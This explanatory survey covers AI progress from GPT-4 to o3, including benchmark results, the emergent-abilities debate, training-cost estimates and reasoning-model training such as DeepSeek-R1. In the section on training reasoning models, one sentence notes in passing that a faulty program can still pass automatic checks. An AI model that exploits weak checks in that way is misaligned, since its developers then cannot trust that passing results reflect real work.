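OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts images as well as text and was pretrained, then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Estimates of its cost therefore come from outsiders, and readers cannot tell from the report how closely OpenAI followed Chinchilla's ratio.

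OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, without training it specifically for those exams. It also reran each exam without the questions it had found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. The percentile in brackets is OpenAI's estimate of the share of human candidates that the model matched or beat.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
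| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE verbal, for graduate admission | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC, a university-level course for schools | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
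| Codeforces programming contests | rating 260 (below 5th) | rating 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 improved most on exams that test knowledge and short chains of reasoning. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE writing or English literature, and it remained weak at contest programming. It solved 67.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. But it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode.

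Human feedback had little effect on the exam scores. On the multiple-choice sections, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, although scores on individual exams rose or fell by up to 13 points. Most of the knowledge behind these scores must therefore have come from pretraining. Tuning greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. But before tuning, the model's confidence in its answers closely matched how often it was right, and tuning weakened that match.

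### Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller runs

A training run of this size is too expensive to repeat, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. It trained small models with the same methods and fitted a curve to their losses:

Loss = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

*C* is training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. The runs used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code.

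OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. Averaged over a group of problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate fell smoothly:

Average of −ln(pass rate) = α / *C*^*k*

If ten times more compute halves this quantity, a small model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts would solve it in 10% with 10 times the compute, 32% with 100 times, and 56% with 1,000 times. A developer could therefore predict a useful ability from a model that almost always fails, as long as it occasionally succeeds.

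OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems because they did not meet that condition well enough, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 did very well.

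### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's bar exam score became its best-known result, but the reported 90th percentile was probably too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the figure in OpenAI's report. The figure fits a score chart from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most February candidates had already failed in July, and they score well below the usual July candidates.

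Half the points on the exam come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three more suitable groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile overall against the last group. The estimates for both first-time groups are approximate because they assume that scores follow a normal distribution. GPT-4's percentile fell from the 90th to the 45th only because the comparison group changed, while its score stayed at 298.

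Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the grading of the essays. GPT-4's passing result is more certain than its percentile. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports a total score of 297, 24 points above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. The graders would have had to inflate the total by more than 24 points for GPT-4's true score to be a failing one there.

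GPT-4 also clearly improved on GPT-3.5. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 50.3% of the questions on a multiple-choice practice exam, where guessing gives 25%. The paper predicted that a language model would soon pass this part of the exam, and GPT-4 did so about three months later.

### MMLU from GPT-2 to o3

MMLU scores cover a longer period than bar exam scores. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many came from practice papers for real exams.

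| Model or group | Year | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, after fine-tuning | 2019 | 32.4% |
| Crowd-workers without special training | | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 67.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
| Estimate for human experts | | 89.8% |
| o3 | 2024 | 93% |

The years are when the models appeared. GPT-2's score is not directly comparable with GPT-3's, because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on question-answering data, including some MMLU questions, but gave GPT-3 only a few examples in its prompt.

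The expert figure is an estimate, not the score of a group that took the test. The team used the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they had no data. GPT-4 came within 3.4 points of this estimate.

Progress was faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021 a group of 73 predicted, on average, that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early, and GPT-4 exceeded it by 23 percentage points.

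MMLU is now of little use for comparing leading models. Epoch AI describes both MMLU and HumanEval as saturated, with o3 at 93% on MMLU and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at 99% on HumanEval. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities for about a year, longer than any model since. OpenAI's *All models* now lists it as shut down.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

On MMLU, the smaller versions of GPT-3 showed no sign of the largest version's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the Chinchilla family, where only the largest of the models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters did well on the standard test.

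Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer could start an expensive training run without knowing what the finished model could do, including whether it would have dangerous abilities.

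Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Exact-match scoring, which may have exaggerated GPT-3's sudden progress in addition, has a larger effect on longer answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability:

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
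| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on each token rises in nearly equal steps, while the exact-match score stays close to zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, most of the curves became smooth.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a similar way. A model may assign more and more probability to the correct option without gaining a point until that option overtakes the others. The gap in size between the two largest versions of GPT-3 also exaggerates the jump on MMLU, because the largest is 13 times the size of the next and the test included nothing in between. Fine-tuning could also raise scores. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering tests, scored 48.9%, higher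 than the full GPT-3.

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast supports Schaeffer's argument, since the pass rate became predictable once the company used the logarithm of the rate. But the forecast left out problems that small models hardly ever solved, and for those Wei's concern remains. Even when the underlying trend is smooth, users may see a useful ability arrive quite suddenly. A program with one wrong token may not run, so partial improvement doesn't help them.

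*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's team accepted that some jumps might be real. The study followed their advice to use continuous measures and still found abrupt changes in small models, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain them. Whether the jumps that Wei's team saw in much larger models have the same cause is still unknown.

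## The first systematic estimates of training cost: 2.4 times a year since 2016

Until 2024, most published training costs came from analysts who each looked at one or a few models and made their own assumptions about chip speeds and prices. A difference between two estimates could reflect those assumptions as easily as a real change in cost. Cottier and colleagues reduced this problem by applying one method to leading models from several years. They first published the study in May 2024 and later revised it. Their figure of 2.4 times a year is the growth rate of amortized cost.

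### Models and prices

The team started with a database of 796 notable AI models and kept the 276 released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had an estimate of training compute. It then selected what it called frontier models, those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The first version of the study estimated costs for 45 of them, and the revision for 41. Some are not language models, such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, which was the most expensive of the 2017 models in the set at an estimated $600,000.

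For each model, the team looked for the type and number of chips, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. It also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental rates, covering 24 types of chip in all.

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have no purchase price because Google does not sell them. The team made a low estimate from the cost of manufacturing a comparable Nvidia chip, and a high one from what Nvidia would charge for a chip of equal performance. For the TPU v4, these estimates were $2,203 and $12,119. The team used the geometric mean (the square root of their product), about $5,200.

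### From chip-hours to dollars

A chip loses value as newer chips do the same work for less money. The study assumes that this happens at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Since 10^0.14 is 1.38, a chip is worth about 28% less after each year. The value at the start of training is therefore:

Starting value = purchase cost / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The training run then uses up a further share of that value:

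Amortized hardware cost = starting value × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.322

One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The yearly rate of loss, 0.322, is 0.14 × ln 10. This linear formula slightly overstates the loss in long runs (32% for a full year instead of 28%). But it needs only the total chip-hours, which analysts can often estimate better than the number of chips or the length of the run.

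BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, is a useful example because its developers published their chip-hours. They used 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The calculation below assumes that training began 1.6 years after the chips became available.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one A100 in 2020 | | $15,000 |
| Add the rest of the server | × 1.66 | $24,900 |
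| Add networking between servers | × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value when training starts | / 10^(0.14 × 1.6) | $18,300 |
| Cost of one chip-hour | × 0.322 / 8,760 | $0.67 |
| Hardware cost of the run | × 1,161,261 | $780,000 |

The study then adds the cost of electricity, which it calculates by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power the hardware typically draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. If electricity made up 9% of the total, the study's average, BLOOM's run would cost about $860,000. The study gives the figure as $0.8 million in one passage and $0.9 million in another.

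The same formulas explain why GPT-4's hardware could cost $800 million to buy while the amortized cost of training was only $40 million. A chip retains 57% of its purchase cost after 21 months on the market, and three months of training use up about 8% of what remains. That is 4.6% of the original price, or $37 million, excluding electricity.

### How fast costs grew

The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date. It repeated the exercise for other ways of measuring cost:

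| Measure | Growth per year, revised study | Growth per year, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost, all frontier models | 2.4 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) | 2.4 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1) |
| Amortized cost, without models trained on TPUs | about 3 | 2.9 (95% interval 2.3 to 3.8) |
| Cost at cloud rental prices | 2.5 | 2.6 (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2) |
| Purchase cost of the hardware | 2.5 (90% interval 2.1 to 3.0) | 2.5 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.0) |

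The revision barely changed the uncertainty in the amortized cost estimate. The revised interval is narrower mainly because it uses a lower confidence level, 90%. At that level, the first interval would run from about 2.1 to 3.0.

The revised trend has an R-squared of 0.58, which means publication date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Systems from about the same time can still differ widely in cost. In Epoch AI's current cost table, OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in December 2019. Meena, a Google chatbot from the following month, cost $200,000 despite using more training compute.

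Cottier and colleagues tested how much the trend depends on their assumptions. A depreciation rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered the average cost by 15%, a rate of 0.18 raised it by 10%, and even a rate of 0.3 raised it by only 30%. Faster depreciation makes the hardware less valuable when training starts but uses up more of that value during the run, so the effects partly cancel out. None of these changes significantly altered the growth rate, which would also stay the same if every model's cost were underestimated by 30%. The growth rate changed little when the team defined the frontier as the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10.

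Including or excluding TPUs affected the estimate more than any other choice. In the first version, excluding them raised the estimated growth rate from 2.4 to 2.9 times a year and the R-squared from 0.61 to 0.77, although only 23 models remained. The faster rate may better describe developers that buy Nvidia chips. OpenAI's estimated training cost rose from $2 million for GPT-3 to $40 million for GPT-4 in 2.8 years, which is also 2.9 times a year.

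### What the money paid for

On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of the amortized cost of a final training run, the rest of the server for 29%, networking between servers for 17% and electricity for 9%. The split between the hardware components is approximate because the team assumed the same networking share for every cluster and based the server share on only three comparisons of chip prices with complete server prices.

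The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of the main run. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took about 63% of the compute. From cases like these, the team estimated that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

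It used this factor to estimate the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. To estimate staff costs, it counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed that most had spent between 5% and 80% of their time on the project, and applied a median yearly cost of $330,000 for a full-time researcher or engineer, including company shares.

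Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost, staff 29% to 49% and electricity 2% to 6%. Not counting pay in company shares, staff made up roughly a fifth to a third. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost for the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million. The staff share stayed similar, so spending on staff seems to have grown about as fast as spending on hardware. These figures cover only four models, so they are weak evidence about later ones.

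Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share of cost, at 49%. Google could get its own chips cheaply, which reduced the hardware share, and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors. The team assumed that 428 of them had spent only about 1% of their time on the model, but thought its estimate of staff costs might still be too high.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey of the field, contains a second set of estimates. Cottier and a colleague also led the work on these, but they multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices. The table compares the results with Epoch AI's amortized costs.

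| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $4.3 million | 2.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6 × 10^23 | $4 million | $6.4 million | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | Google | 3.6 × 10^23 | $0.2 million | $1.3 million | 6.6 |
| PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million | $12.4 million | 4.1 |
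| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $78.4 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $191.4 million | 6.4 |

Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice the amortized costs for models trained on Nvidia chips, and four to seven times the amortized costs for Google's models. These ratios are rough because the amortized costs are rounded. A rental price includes the cloud company's profit and its other costs. For Google's models, the gap also includes the difference between what Google charges customers for a TPU and what the chip costs to make.

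Which model was the most expensive depends on the method. At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, matching the ratio of their training compute. By the amortized method, it cost a quarter less than GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues give two reasons: Google avoided the high profit margin on Nvidia's chips, and the TPU v4 had lost more than half its value in the two years between its announcement and Gemini Ultra's training.

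Whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 cost more therefore depends on an uncertain chip price. If the TPU v4 cost Google $12,119, the study's high estimate, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost would be more than $60 million, well above GPT-4's. The study gives a 90% range of 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate for models trained on TPUs, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a third figure for GPT-4. Fortune (2024) reports that he put the training cost at "more than" $100 million and describes the remark as vague. He may have been including costs beyond the final training run. If the $90 million for hardware made up 47% to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, as in the four-model study, the total was about $140 million to $190 million, which would fit Altman's figure. But the 90% range for the amortized cost of the final run extends to $160 million, so he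 could also have meant that run alone.

GPT-2's cost is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates $4,000, while *The Cost of Training NLP Models* gave $80,000 for a single training run of a model that size. The $4,000 estimate also implies that each operation cost about a third as much as for GPT-3, even though GPT-3 came out more than a year later. Growth rates that start from GPT-2 are therefore much less reliable than those that start from GPT-3.

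### Checks and omissions

Few developers have published both their chip use and their costs, so the team could check its estimates for only two models. The BLOOM project had a budget of about $3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. This implies that the run cost roughly $1.2 million, which is between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million and the cloud estimate of $2 million. Meta's training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate for that model was $1.5 million, and the amortized estimate was $0.7 million.

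In both cases the amortized estimate was too low, by about two thirds for OPT-175B. This may be partly because it measures what the hardware costs its owner, not what a user pays for access. Neither check provides much evidence about the accuracy of estimates for the largest models, because GPT-4 used almost 50 times as much compute as OPT-175B.

The estimate for GPT-4 relies on third-party reports about its hardware and training time, and some inputs for other models are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each record by its expected accuracy. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

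The study leaves out the cost of buildings, training data and interest on loans for hardware. These omissions make its estimates for each model too low, but they would distort the growth rate only if the missing costs grew faster or slower than the rest. Data costs could have grown faster if developers had begun to pay for text they once collected for free, but the study has no figures on this.

### Why compute grew faster than cost

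The estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year summarizes several trends measured by Epoch AI:

| Group of models | Period | Growth in compute per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
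| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5 | 3 to 10 |

Training compute for the largest models grew faster before 2018. One explanation is that early experiments used far less compute than was available and could expand quickly, while runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Compute for language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 as they caught up with the largest systems in other areas of AI, but this growth slowed around the time of GPT-3. Epoch AI more recently estimated that compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

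If compute grew 4.2 times a year and cost grew 2.4 times, a dollar bought about 1.75 times as much compute as the year before. Epoch AI split the growth in compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69 times a year, the length of the run 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times.

The first two factors add chip-hours, which developers pay for. Together they multiplied chip-hours by 2.6 a year, close to the growth in cost. Compute grew faster than cost mostly because an hour on a new, faster chip delivers more operations without costing proportionately more.

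Nvidia's P100 cost $5,699 in 2016 and could perform 19 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Its A100 cost $15,000 in 2020 and could perform 312 trillion. The price rose 2.6-fold and the speed 16-fold, so speed per dollar rose about 6-fold in four years, or about 60% a year. Over a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

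Some of this improvement came from lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, and neural networks usually tolerate the small rounding errors. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on specialized circuits called tensor cores made chips about 10 times faster. It also found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic rose 36% a year. A switch to shorter numbers gives a one-time gain, and developers cannot halve the length of numbers indefinitely.

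If training costs grow 2.4 times a year and performance per dollar improves by 49%, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year. Developers may also have used their chips more efficiently. Among 22 models with data, the share of the chips' peak speed that developers achieved rose by about 1.1 times a year, which would bring compute growth to 3.9 times a year.

The choice of models could easily explain the remaining difference. The 4.2-fold trend excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related Go system, AlphaGo Master, both of which used unusually large amounts of compute for 2017. When Epoch AI includes them, it finds that compute has grown by only 3.3 times a year since 2018. The cost study also includes AlphaGo Zero, so the 3.3-fold trend is based on a more similar set of models. Compared with that trend, compute per dollar may have grown by about 1.4 times a year, which better chips alone could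 explain.

Most of this problem doesn't arise with OpenAI's models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, estimated cost rose 20-fold while compute rose 67-fold. The cost of each operation fell by a factor of 3.4 in 2.8 years, or about 1.5 per year, which is almost exactly the average rate of improvement in chips.

Training compute grew more because of higher spending than because computation got cheaper. Cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and compute by a factor of 4.2, so spending accounts for about 61% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the increase in compute since 2010 to higher spending.

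### The forecast of a billion-dollar model

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They began with GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and assumed that costs would keep growing at 2.4 times a year. The start of 2027 is 3.8 years after GPT-4's release:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The result changes considerably across the 90% interval for the growth rate:

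| Growth per year | Cost at the start of 2027 | Date at which cost reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $0.56 billion | November 2027 |
| 2.4 | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| 2.9 | $2.3 billion | March 2026 |

The projection's starting point, GPT-4's cost, is a larger source of error. With growth fixed at 2.4 times a year, the 90% range for that cost, $12 million to $160 million, gives projected costs from $0.33 billion to $4.5 billion. GPT-4 was also unusually expensive for its time. The other 2023 models in Epoch AI's cost table range from $2 million to $30 million, so the projection assumes that the cost of the most expensive model grows at the same rate as the cost of a typical frontier model.

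Some people in the industry expected costs to rise faster. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The 2.4-fold trend gives about $190 million for the end of 2024, although Amodei may have been counting more than amortized hardware and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million to train, compared with about $300 million on the trend.

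Such a projection assumes that developers can keep raising enough money and securing enough electricity. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues call investment a key potential bottleneck, because investors will pay for larger runs only if they expect the models to earn enough. The power needed to train frontier models grew by an estimated 2.2 times a year, reaching about 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra. At that rate, one training run would need a gigawatt in 2028. The ten largest power plants in the United States have capacities of 3 to 7 gigawatts.

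## From GPT-4o to o3, 2024: models trained to reason at length

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, in December. Both scored far higher in mathematics, science and programming than GPT-4o, the company's main model that year. Loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026 suggest that better pretraining contributed very little to the improvement.

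### Doubts about larger pretraining runs

GPT-4 led other models for about a year, until Anthropic and Google released models of similar strength in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the longest lead since then was o1's, which lasted a little over three months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 and could also handle sound, but it was a much smaller advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

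In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger models were improving less than their developers had hoped. One was an OpenAI model code-named Orion. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its pretraining loss became public only in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. These losses measure how well each base model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-4.5's was 0.876.

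Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, GPT-4.5 made about 15 months' worth of progress in the nine months after GPT-4o. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving. The disappointment in 2024 was about how much a lower loss was worth to users.

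### How developers train a model to reason

Researchers already knew that models do better when they write out their working. In 2022 a Google team put worked solutions into the prompts of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so if the answer has to be the next token, the model has only one pass through its network to find it. Writing 1,000 tokens of working first gives it 1,000 more passes and lets it refer back to intermediate results.

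Prompting relies on patterns the model learned from its pretraining text, which mostly contains finished solutions and few false starts. Developers of reasoning models instead train a pretrained model further on a large set of problems whose answers software can check, such as numbers or programs that must pass tests. The model generates several chains of reasoning for each problem, and the software checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful chains and lowers it for those in the others.

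Nobody has to grade the individual steps. Chains of reasoning are more likely to end in a correct answer when the model checks a result or tries a second method, so training reinforces these habits and the chains grow longer. Automatic checks are also harder to exploit than the reward model behind InstructGPT, although a faulty program can still pass its tests.

This method works only if the starting model sometimes succeeds, because when every chain fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it.

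### Two scaling curves for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Two charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. In both, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line.

A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. If the gain were 20 points, a model at 30% would need 10 times the compute to reach 50% and 100 times to reach 70%. OpenAI did not give the amounts of compute, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute an extra point required.

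Test-time compute can also go into separate attempts at the same problem. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. The results for o1 depended on how many attempts it had:

| How OpenAI obtained o1's answer | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% |
| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a trained scoring function | 93% |

OpenAI's statement that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States is based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached using multiple attempts at each problem. With a single attempt, which is all a student gets, o1 averaged 11.1.

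The number of attempts mattered in programming too. A version of o1 with extra programming training attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It ranked in the 49th percentile when limited to 50 submissions per problem, as contestants are, and scored above the gold-medal threshold when allowed 10,000.

The models improved less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. OpenAI's human raters preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Sequoia Capital's interview with three of o1's developers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, also describes o1 as better at mathematics than at essays.

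### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

OpenAI did not publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with a paper that explained how it worked. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token.

In a first experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without showing it any worked examples. The result was R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules rewarded a correct result and the requested format. The training software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

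Advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The table shows the advantages if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
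|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

A correct answer changes the model more when correct answers to that question are rare. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never answers correctly, so developers need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Comparing answers within a group also saves DeepSeek from training a second large network to estimate how well the model should do on each question.

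R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to roughly 10,000 during training, although no rule rewarded length. *Reasoning Models*, a set of study notes on the paper, reports that R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that its accuracy reached 86.7% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used. The September version of o1 scored 74.4% on a single attempt.

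R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. **First examples.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable chains of reasoning.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The model practised on checkable problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **More fine-tuning.** DeepSeek had the model generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set twice over.
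4. **Reinforcement learning on all tasks.** Rules still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models based on preferences scored more open-ended requests.

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below o1's 75.7%. DeepSeek showed that a fairly simple method was enough to come close to o1's performance, although OpenAI may have used a different one.

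DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. The model reached 47.0% on AIME this way, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Small models could thus gain more from training on a strong model's reasoning than from reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about o3

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote in December 2024 that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, published when o3 became available in April 2025, says the company increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer by another factor of ten, and that performance was still rising with more compute. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the released model when to use tools, such as web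 search and a Python interpreter.

OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size, total training compute, practice problems or base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the company's models as modifications of one another and offers its "best guess" at their family tree, which OpenAI keeps secret. Some outsiders supposed that o3 ran a separate search program over many possible chains of reasoning. McAleese's description suggests that it did not do this to produce a single answer, though OpenAI could still generate many answers and choose among them.

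### Scores on five benchmarks

The o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 was not quite the model it released four months later, and their scores differ:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | o3, announced | o3, released | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% | 96.7% | 91.6% | Typically 4 to 6 of 15 problems |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 69.7% (experts with PhDs) |
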